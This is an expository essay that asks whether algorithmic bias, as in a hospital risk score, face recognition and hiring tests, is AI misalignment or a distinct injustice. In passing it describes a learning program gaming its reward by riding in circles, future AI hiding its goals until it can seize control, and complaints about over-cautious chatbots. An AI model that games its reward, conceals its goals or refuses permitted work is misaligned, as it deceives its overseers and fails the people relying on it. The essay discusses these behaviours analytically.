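# Is Algorithmic Bias a Form of AI Misalignment or a Distinct Injustice?

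## What bias and misalignment mean, and one case described both ways

Algorithmic bias, in the moral rather than purely statistical sense, is a wrongful, systematic difference in how an automated system treats or serves groups of people. An AI system is aligned when what it does agrees with some standard, which may be its developer's intentions, the good of society or humanity's safety from the system itself. Some writers, most prominently Brian Christian, hold that a biased algorithm has a badly specified objective and is therefore a present-day case of the alignment problem. Others, including the sociologist Ruha Benjamin and the AI researchers Deborah Raji, Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, hold that biased systems often do what their owners want, and that the wrong lies in unequal power.

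Both descriptions have a claim on an algorithm that American hospitals have used to decide which patients get extra care.

### The care-management algorithm

Many American health systems run "care management" programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that ranks patients by risk. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest. Optum, a health services company, sells it, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity it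 predicts, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

A score above the 97th percentile marked a patient for the programme automatically. A score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

The programme is meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but insurance databases don't record need. The developers therefore used total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for need. The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race) and predicted the next year's spending. This looks sensible, because sicker people generally cost more. But a Black patient generates, on average, $1,801 less in costs per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses.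 The algorithm therefore predicts lower spending for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, which gives them lower risk scores.

This is hard to see in the raw averages, because Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. They cost more because they were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses against 1.20, but they had nearly 60% more illnesses and cost only 12% more. Sendhil Mullainathan, the study's senior author, told Chakradhar (2019), in *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, that one might have expected the opposite bias, since patients whom the system serves badly should be sicker and so be flagged more often.

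At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score (4.8 compared with 3.8). Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The gap in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death. To measure the harm in places, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically marked patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

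That second figure comes from a simulation that uses patients' recorded health, and an algorithm that has to predict health produces a smaller improvement. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the quantity to predict (the "label" in machine learning). Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The illness model was modestly worse at identifying high-spending patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

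The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. With a new label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

### Two readings of the fault

Obermeyer and colleagues trace the bias to the label, meaning the outcome the algorithm was built to predict, which was cost. They think cost was a reasonable choice, made without malice. An industry evaluation had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies build similar tools. On their account, choosing a different label removes most of the bias and requires no new statistical technique. "Label biases are fixable," they conclude. Mullainathan made a more general point to Chakradhar,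 that algorithms are "only as good as the objectives we give them". The title of Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describes the mechanism well.

In the same issue of *Science*, Benjamin's commentary *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019) praises the study but objects to its language. Benjamin asks why less money was spent on Black patients, and writes that "Black patients do not 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less." The study had attributed part of the spending gap to "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health care system, and had listed reduced trust among the possible causes. Benjamin thinks the problem is medicine's lack of trustworthiness rather than patients' reduced trust, and that racism, both structural and interpersonal, causes the poor care.

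Benjamin also imagines the tool at work in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with what proved to be cancer. A cost-based score would have underestimated the care she needed, and the hospital would have sent her home. In reality, Lacks entered a segregated ward. Benjamin argues that the spending records of an openly discriminatory system become the training data of an apparently neutral one. She has built this claim into a wider theory of technology and race.

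Both readings rest on the same facts but differ over which one counts as the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves discuss poverty, distance, discrimination by doctors and the legacy of the Tuskegee syphilis study. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care. Cost fails as a proxy for need only because spending is unequal, and Benjamin observes that if institutions valued Black people more, the same tool might work similarly for everyone. But unequal spending would not have distorted this ranking if the developers had predicted illness instead of cost. Removing either the unequal spending or the use of cost as a proxy would eliminate most of the bias in the scores, so the case is easy to describe either way.

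### Bias, misspecification and structural injustice

Part of the confusion comes from the word "bias", which has both a statistical and a moral sense. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimator's expected value and the true value of what it estimates, and it need not wrong anyone. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, contrast this with the moral sense, in which bias means prejudice, discrimination or unjust treatment. They are wary of a proposal by the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London to cover both senses with one neutral definition, "deviation from a standard", because if every deviation is a bias, no system will ever be free of bias, and a company can dismiss a complaint about racism as a demand for the impossible.

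The medical case shows how far apart the senses can come. Obermeyer and colleagues tested for calibration, which asks whether a given score means the same thing for both groups. Write *R* for the risk score, *Y* for the outcome, and *B* and *W* for Black and White patients. The algorithm is unbiased in this sense if

E[*Y* | *R*, *B*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *W*],

that is, if Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. Let *Y* be cost and the equation very nearly holds: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Let *Y* be illness and it fails badly. An auditor who checked only the quantity that the algorithm predicts would have passed it.

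A better algorithm would not have helped either. Black patients generate lower costs at the same level of health, so the more accurately a model predicts cost, the more reliably it understates their illness. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, the error in a proxy follows a pattern in many settings, as when arrests stand in for offending, although researchers often assume it is random. Here the error followed race, which does more damage than random error would.

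Objective misspecification means giving a system a goal or measure that differs from what its makers wanted. Applying the term means comparing the goal in the code with the goal someone had in mind, which requires first deciding whose goal to use.

Structural injustice is unfair disadvantage that institutions and ordinary practices produce together, even if no individual is prejudiced. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, to whom the idea owes most, gives the example of Sandy, a single mother who loses her flat when a developer buys the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car to commute from somewhere cheaper, and then cannot pay the three months' rent her new landlord wants in advance. She faces homelessness even though everyone she deals with may have behaved decently and legally. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, apply the idea to the care-management algorithm. Stereotypes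 that shape how doctors respond, the distance from Black neighbourhoods to clinics, and Black patients' weaker trust in the medical system, whose roots they call largely unclear, may each lower spending a little, and the algorithm reflects their combined effect. Benjamin is less forgiving, since she points to interpersonal racism as well as structural racism.

### Three meanings of alignment

The meaning of "misaligned" is no more settled than that of "biased". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what is supposed to be aligned and with what. They find three common pairs of answers.

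| Meaning | What should be aligned | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
| Social Judiciousness | The system as people actually use it | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of very capable future AI | Goals that do not lead to AI seizing control |

Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what "we" want it to do. In the medical case, the verdict depends on who "we" are. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, and by that goal it was misaligned. They also grant that the programme exists at least in part to reduce costs, and Benjamin notes that the Affordable Care Act had put hospitals under pressure to spend less. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an abstract that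 preceded the full study, is blunter than the published version. It states that cost is "being appropriately optimized" from the private perspective of hospitals and insurers, but that society also cares about health. On this view, the algorithm was aligned with its buyers, whose goals differed from society's.

The manufacturer's conduct is some evidence on the other side. It checked the finding on its own data and worked with the researchers on a new label, which suggests it had not wanted the disparity. But it could still have wanted the thing that produced the disparity.

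Intent matters much less under Social Judiciousness. A system is misaligned in this sense if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, "create, perpetuate, or exacerbate undesirable societal trends". An algorithm that steers extra care away from sick Black patients does that whatever its makers intended. Jha and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wish, but leaves its users addicted or polarised. Such a system can succeed at Task Reliability and still fail at Social Judiciousness. They also stress that alignment must now cover the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the software together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Anyone who uses "misaligned" in this sense already accepts much of Benjamin's argument.

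Takeover Avoidance has little bearing on this case. It concerns future systems, more capable than people, that pursue their own objectives and hide them until nobody can interfere. The care-management algorithm only produces a score. One can argue that the difficulty of writing down what people really want is the same in both cases, but that is an argument by analogy, and the hospital data cannot settle it.

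### Who must act, and what counts as a repair

If the fault is a badly chosen label, the people who choose labels must fix it, and they can measure their success by the gap in illness between groups at equal scores. Buyers can press them by asking a question from *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* that would have caught this case, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. One vendor's correction does not change practice across the industry, and *Bias in AI systems* (2026) still names billing-code proxies as a common source of racial bias in clinical risk scores.

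Letting doctors make the final decision does little to correct the bias. The patients the hospital enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9% Black.

Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, ask who has the power to pick an algorithm's objective, a question that comes before whether to call the problem bias or misalignment. Here a vendor picked the objective and health systems bought the algorithm. If that arrangement stays in place, a repair depends on the vendor's continuing goodwill, or on outsiders getting the access that Obermeyer's team had and most researchers lack. *Promoting racial equity in digital health* separates "remediating"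 immediate needs, which includes fixing the algorithm, from "removing" power structures, which would begin with making proprietary systems transparent enough for others to examine.

If the fault is the unequal spending itself, more people must act, and it is less clear who they are. Benjamin wants tools that assess how institutions produce risk, so that the public can hold them to account. Himmelreich and Lim separate that kind of responsibility from blame. Someone who accidentally spills water on another person's laptop isn't to blame but still ought to pay for the repair. Similarly, hospitals, insurers, software firms and the state can owe a remedy for a pattern that none of them intended, though it is harder to say how much each owes.

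The two repairs also differ in how many people they would help and how soon. A new label could soon bring more nursing time to sick Black patients, but the programme enrolled only 1.3% of the sample. For everyone else the $1,801 gap would remain, because doctors would still not make some referrals and patients would still be unable to get to some appointments. Closing that gap would make cost a fairer proxy without any change to the model. But it would take far longer than retraining, and in the meantime the programme would keep missing sick people if it still used the old label.

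## The case that bias is a form of misalignment

When the science writer Brian Christian began a book on machine learning in 2016, two kinds of warning about AI were in circulation. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* dealt with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* dealt with scoring systems that employers, lenders and courts were already using. Christian suspected that the researchers worried about each were working on the same problem. *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) therefore uses the term in its title for threats to humanity's survival as well as for résumé filters with a gender bias and parole algorithms that seem to assess Black and White defendants differently.

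### One project

In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian says that fairness research and technical safety research are "really part of the same project", because both try to make machine-learning systems do what people want. A designer has to turn an intention into a number for the system to maximise, and loses part of the meaning in doing so. This problem arises both in a parole model with six parameters and in a language model with 100 billion.

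One of Christian's examples involves no social groups. In the 1990s, Danish researchers trained a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination and gave it points for progress. They did not deduct points for moving away, so the program rode in circles and collected points on half of each lap.

An example much closer to the hospital algorithm appears in Shah (2020), who, reviewing the book *The Alignment Problem*, quotes its account of a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. The model learned to associate asthma with lower risk. The pattern was real, but only because doctors sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment kept them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

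Extra treatment made sick people look safe in the pneumonia data, and too little spending made sick people look cheap to treat in the care-management data. Both models misrepresented patients' health because their data reflected how hospitals had treated those patients. Only one of these errors is a racial injustice, but an engineer could look for both by asking what the recorded outcome measures. This is good evidence that the two fields share a technical problem, though it doesn't show that this problem accounts for all of the injustice.

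About half the people Christian consulted agreed with the hunch and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, agreed early and called the two "really intimately related problems" even at a technical level. Christian's impression, which is not based on a survey, is that opinion has since moved towards this view.

Christian also noticed a weakness in how safety theorists usually frame alignment. In their papers, a human, H, builds a robot, R, and the question is whether R will do what H has in mind. But users of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had not built it. They could not retrain it at will, and OpenAI could cut off their access.

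### The failure types of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) turned abstract worries about AI into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. It deals with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Some accidents happen because the objective is wrong, so the system causes side effects or finds a way to score well without doing the task. Others happen because the right objective is too hard to check often, so the system learns from an easier substitute. Still others happen when a system explores dangerously while learning or meets conditions unlike those in its training data.

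Many cases of bias fit this scheme. A system that uses cost in place of illness has the wrong objective. A face-recognition system that fails on minorities because its makers trained it mostly on White faces has met conditions unlike its training data. Stereotyping by language models fits too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the usual training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that reproduces the web's stereotypes may predict the next word very well.

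But Amodei and colleagues listed fairness with privacy and security as a related concern, not as a kind of accident. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later wrote a critical reply to their paper.

Some disputes about bias also resist the scheme. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than their White counterparts to have received a high score. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of high scorers who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly marks as high-risk. It follows from the definitions that

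FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false-negative rate of 40% in each of two groups. If half of one group reoffends, its false-positive rate is 40%. If 30% of the other group reoffends, its false-positive rate is about 17%. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, nobody can equalise all three measures. Christian's book covers this result. The result limits the thesis because "objective misspecification" implies that the makers want something coherent which the code fails to capture. Here people want several kinds of equality that are incompatible, and someone has to choose between them.

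### Dissent within AI safety

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper and a pioneer of training models on human feedback, defines alignment more narrowly. In the essay "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications" (2022), Christiano describes it as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want, and argues that the main reason to solve it is to avoid a catastrophe such as human extinction. Companies can use the same techniques to make a chatbot inoffensive, but Christiano treats whether they should as a separate question on which reasonable people differ. Christiano worried that users annoyed by over-cautious chatbots would turn against alignment research itself.

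Under this definition, a biased system can be perfectly aligned if its designer wanted the bias or didn't care about it. Christiano's argument is partly strategic, since almost everyone can agree that AI should not kill them. The technical problems still overlap, because a designer who wants a fair system and gets an unfair one also has an alignment problem in Christiano's sense.

In 2020 Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, judged fairness research more favorably, though by a standard many fairness researchers would find odd. Critch rated fields by how much they help "existential safety", the prevention of human extinction, and put fairness well above preference learning, the field behind training on human feedback. One reason was that fairness researchers already think about many stakeholders at once. Another was that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone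 a say. These reasons make fairness research useful to safety, but they don't show that a biased parole score is a smaller case of the same problem as an AI takeover.

### Where the laboratories put bias

Companies that build large models mostly treat bias as something alignment should cover, but often test for it separately. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) that alignment needs principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, which makes fairness part of the standard for alignment. "Ethical and social risks of harm from language models" (Weidinger et al., 2021) lists discrimination in the first of its six areas of risk.

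Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI included "not being biased" among a user's implicit intentions, along with being truthful. They acknowledged that their method aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their hired labellers and themselves, rather than with "human values" in general.

Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) put tests for political and discriminatory bias in its part on safeguards. A separate "alignment assessment" covered problems such as deception and hidden goals. This division resembles Christiano's, although Anthropic trains its models to avoid both kinds of problem.

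Both companies also test political even-handedness. In Anthropic's method, published in November 2025, testers make the same request from opposing political positions, and another model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful and acknowledge the other side equally. In OpenAI's test of October 2025, questions on the same topic range in wording from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published behaviour rules, its models should take an objective point of view by default. A model that leans to one side therefore breaks its developer's rule and is misaligned even in the narrow sense of not behaving as its developer intended.

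### Does alignment training remove bias?

If bias is misalignment, we can hope that better alignment will reduce it, but early results were poor. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on demonstrations and rankings from 40 contractors to produce InstructGPT. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it did not do significantly better on two standard tests of social bias.

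Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models texts in African American English or standardised American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models with human-feedback training, produced only positive stereotypes when asked directly about African Americans and only negative ones about speakers of the dialect. The training had improved what the models said about race but had not removed their prejudice against the dialect. However, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models and found clear favouritism towards an ingroup in nearly all the base models but only some of the tuned ones.

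*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that differ only in alignment training. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, say, black goes with "revolver" and white with "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. Alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6% of answers to 8.1%, but implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50% on the implicit prompts.

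The second result is weaker than it looks, because "black" and "white" are also colours. When Sun and colleagues specified that they meant colours, the aligned model gave almost the same answers (93.6%). When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5%. They propose that the aligned model interprets the ambiguous words as colours, so its training against racism is not triggered. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the internal activity for "black" and "white" with activity recorded from a prompt clearly about race, and bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports their explanation, and it means that much of the apparent rise in racial bias may be a change in how the model interprets the words.

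### What reward models reward

Christian has since gone to Oxford and studied the machinery of alignment directly. Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the usual assumption is

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

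where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The reward model learns only which answer won. A word that turns up often in losing answers can therefore pick up a low score of its own, even if the raters had nothing against the word.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In the two models they describe most closely, words for love or freedom scored highest. Ordinary terms for Black and gay people scored near the bottom, among slurs and words for violence, or among scraps of computer code.

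The human baseline came from 1.8 million comparisons on a website where volunteers rank things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers are not a representative sample, and the models' rankings differed from theirs on many other items, but few gaps were this large.

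Christian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training for harmlessness is the cause, since identity terms may appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. Two other findings fit this explanation. "Human sexual activity" dropped almost as far, from 45th to 5,913th, and in a search for longer answers with one of the models, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers both to the question about the greatest thing and to one about the worst. That looks more like avoiding a topic than judging a group to be bad, although an assistant that learned to avoid mentioning Jews or Black people would still wrong them. How much of the pattern reaches finished chatbots is unknown.

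*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of bias in the same ten models. It compares words for agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with words for communion, such as "love" and "family". Across 54 versions of the question, reward models built on Llama leaned towards agency and those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards communion, a difference that does not directly harm any group of people.

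The researchers traced the difference to the base models, before any training on human preferences. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run with 77,000 comparisons. Reducing it substantially required around 100,000 comparisons or more, and it remained after more than 630,000 in a pair of models that other researchers had trained by a different method. So a reward model's scores partly reflect web text rather than the human judgments they are supposed to represent. The researchers did not show that the low scores for identity groups have the same origin.

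A reward model is a proxy for human judgment. When it scores an answer lower because the answer names a minority, that is a clear case of a misspecified objective, which supports Christian's classification. Alignment training can therefore introduce bias as well as reduce it.

### Repairing one bias at a time

Developers can also train against a particular bias. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, did this for gender bias in three small models from 2023 and 2024, using a set of multiple-choice questions called BBQ. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't show who is, so the right answer is "Not answerable". The other version includes the evidence needed to answer.

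The researchers rewarded three models for correct answers on gender and then tested them for nine kinds of bias. Overall accuracy rose in every category, by an average of 14.5, 7.6 and 3.7 percentage points in the three models. These gains hid declines on the ambiguous questions, where accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models and accuracy on sexual orientation and disability fell only in Llama.

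This result is more a warning about method than evidence of a general rule about alignment, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark and part of the largest gain came from a model learning to answer in the required format. Safety researchers would still recognise the pattern as a side effect, which is the first problem on the 2016 list.

### Language models as recruiters

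Recent tests come closest to real decisions in hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

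Gao and colleagues think alignment training explains the reversal. Their data are consistent with that, but they had only one model from 2023, and developers changed much besides alignment training between generations. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they did not compare models before and after alignment. They also regard favouring Black applicants as a failure of equal treatment, so by their standard the later training overcorrected.

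Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models in November 2026 and found little or no bias in response to names that signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste. They also cite an earlier experiment by An and colleagues (2025), in which several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to those of Black men. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), An and colleagues attribute the advantage for women to debiasing that corrects gender bias on the surface but leaves stereotypes about combinations of race and gender intact. An audit that reports one average for all Black applicants could miss the lower scores for Black men.

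Models may also show little bias in simple tests but more in realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found minimal bias when they gave models simple hiring prompts and instructions not to discriminate. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and showed no sign of the bias.

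The remedy Karvonen and Marks propose comes from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which safety researchers also use to make models more honest. They find the direction in a model's internal activity that separates, say, Black from White candidates. Then they move each new candidate's activity to the midpoint along that direction. If **v** is the activity, **u** the direction (with length 1) and *b* the midpoint, the edited activity is

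**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**.

This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, usually below 1, with little loss of general ability in most of the models. Sun and colleagues had reduced bias by doing the opposite, making a model more aware of race, so there is no general rule that a model should or shouldn't represent it. Still, both teams addressed discrimination with tools that safety researchers use on other unwanted behaviour, as one would expect from Amodei's remark about technical kinship. But the edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed commercial model cannot make it without the vendor's help.

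## The case that bias is an injustice that talk of alignment hides

A technical repair helps only if someone who controls the system wants to make it. Critics of the alignment view start from cases where nobody in control wants to, because the system already gives its owners what they asked for. Words such as "misalignment" and "accident" suggest that a well-meaning designer made a mistake. The critics think this draws attention away from what the owners chose and from the people who had no say in the choice.

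### The New Jim Code

Benjamin sets out the theory behind her commentary on the hospital algorithm in her book *Race After Technology* (2019). Its central term, the "New Jim Code", alludes to Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South until the 1960s. The term covers technologies that reproduce existing inequities but that people promote and see as "more objective or progressive" than the discriminatory systems of the past, according to the definition Hopkins quotes in a review of the book.

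Benjamin describes four forms. In engineered inequity, a design openly amplifies a social hierarchy. Default discrimination happens when designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. In coded exposure, cameras and software fail to register Black people in some settings and watch them too closely in others. Technological benevolence covers products presented as fixes for bias that end up deepening it.

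The chapter *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice* gives an example of the last form, an American start-up called Promise. Many people sit in local jails before trial only because they can't afford bail. Promise offers counties a way to release them and track them with an app and GPS. A county can spend up to $200 a day to jail someone, while Promise can charge $17. Benjamin grants that constant tracking is arguably better than a cell, but she objects that it extends the prison system into everyday life and makes it easier to send people back for technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions rather than new crimes.

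A misspecified objective is hard to find here, since the counties wanted cheap supervision and the company supplied it. Tracking benefits people who would otherwise have stayed in jail and harms those whom a judge would otherwise have released without conditions. Benjamin's argument depends on the second group being large.

Benjamin also rejects the idea that racism requires intent. An insurance adjuster who indifferently applies a credit score can perpetuate past discrimination with "no malice needed", as she puts it in *Engineered Inequity*. In *Default Discrimination*, she proposes treating a glitch as "not an aberration but a form of evidence" about how the whole system operates.

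But some of Benjamin's own cases fit the alignment view quite well. In 2016 a group called Youth Laboratories ran a beauty contest judged by software, and more than 6,000 people from about 100 countries sent in photographs. All but six of the 44 winners were White, and only one finalist had visibly dark skin. The organisers were dismayed that the software had missed their goal. Benjamin would add that the goal deserved more scrutiny than the software's failure to meet it, since the organisers also hoped to read people's health from their faces.

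### Accurate face recognition

"Gender Shades" (2018), the best-known audit of a biased system, also began with a technical failure. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by skin type. The three products had overall error rates of about 6% to 12%. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM.

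When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of them. The companies in the first audit cut their error rates quickly after it embarrassed them, which is a point in favour of treating the bias as an engineering fault.

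Buolamwini doesn't think accuracy is enough. Software that recognises every face equally well can still help the police track protesters or a government monitor a minority, and a more accurate system does this better. Improving accuracy also causes harm. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, point out that developers need millions of faces to train and test such systems, and regard collecting them as a widespread violation of privacy. In 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google had sought out homeless people with dark skin in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards for scans of their faces.

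The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, introduces an interview with Buolamwini by saying that she challenges the assumptions of technology leaders who advocate "alignment". Her argument about accurate surveillance gives one reason to challenge them. A facial recognition system that helps a police force do what it wants is aligned with that police force. Safety researchers usually call this "misuse", so they need not overlook it. But calling it misuse implies that the police have departed from the system's proper use, and if a company built the system for police work, they may be using it as intended.

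### Whose accident?

Raji and Dobbe use the safety researchers' own 2016 list of accident types to make their argument. They match three of the types to real failures and ask what the list leaves out.

The first type is dangerous exploration during learning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla crashed after failing to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but had come to rely on it too heavily, and Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention did not work. Both cars had the kind of safeguard that a technical paper might recommend, but people did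 not use it.

Raji and Dobbe somewhat overstate the official finding on Uber by reporting the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced the contributing causes to the company's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe's main point still holds, since both investigations looked beyond the software.

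IBM's Watson illustrates scalable oversight, the problem of a goal that takes too many resources to check often. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a Watson tool to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the tool from using patients' records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. Its advice was often too general to be useful. A new drug for tumours with a particular mutation won approval on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project closed before any doctor relied on the tool to treat a patient.

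The Netflix case bears most directly on designers' intentions. For a contest to improve its recommendations, the company published customers' film ratings with the names removed. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that they could identify some of the customers, and a class action followed. Better recommendations were exactly what Netflix wanted, but pursuing them harmed other people. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have backed down without the unusually strong protection American law gives video records. They conclude that safety research should stop assuming "benevolent designer intent" and examine who has the power to set a system's goals, sometimes knowingly against the well-being of people with less influence.

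None of these cases is mainly about discrimination. They are good evidence that organisations cause failures that a list of technical faults would miss, but organisations also cause such failures that harm everyone alike. To show racial injustice, one also needs Benjamin's argument, or something like it, about who usually lacks the influence.

For "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences line by line and recorded every quality that the researchers presented as a merit. They found 59 values, and the most common included performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 of the papers explained how the work met a social need, and one discussed possible harm. The sample comes from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before one of the two conferences began to require statements on social impact,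 and researchers may care about things they leave out of a paper. Still, there was little sign of concern for fairness in these papers, which counts against the view that bias arises when developers have that concern but fail to encode it.

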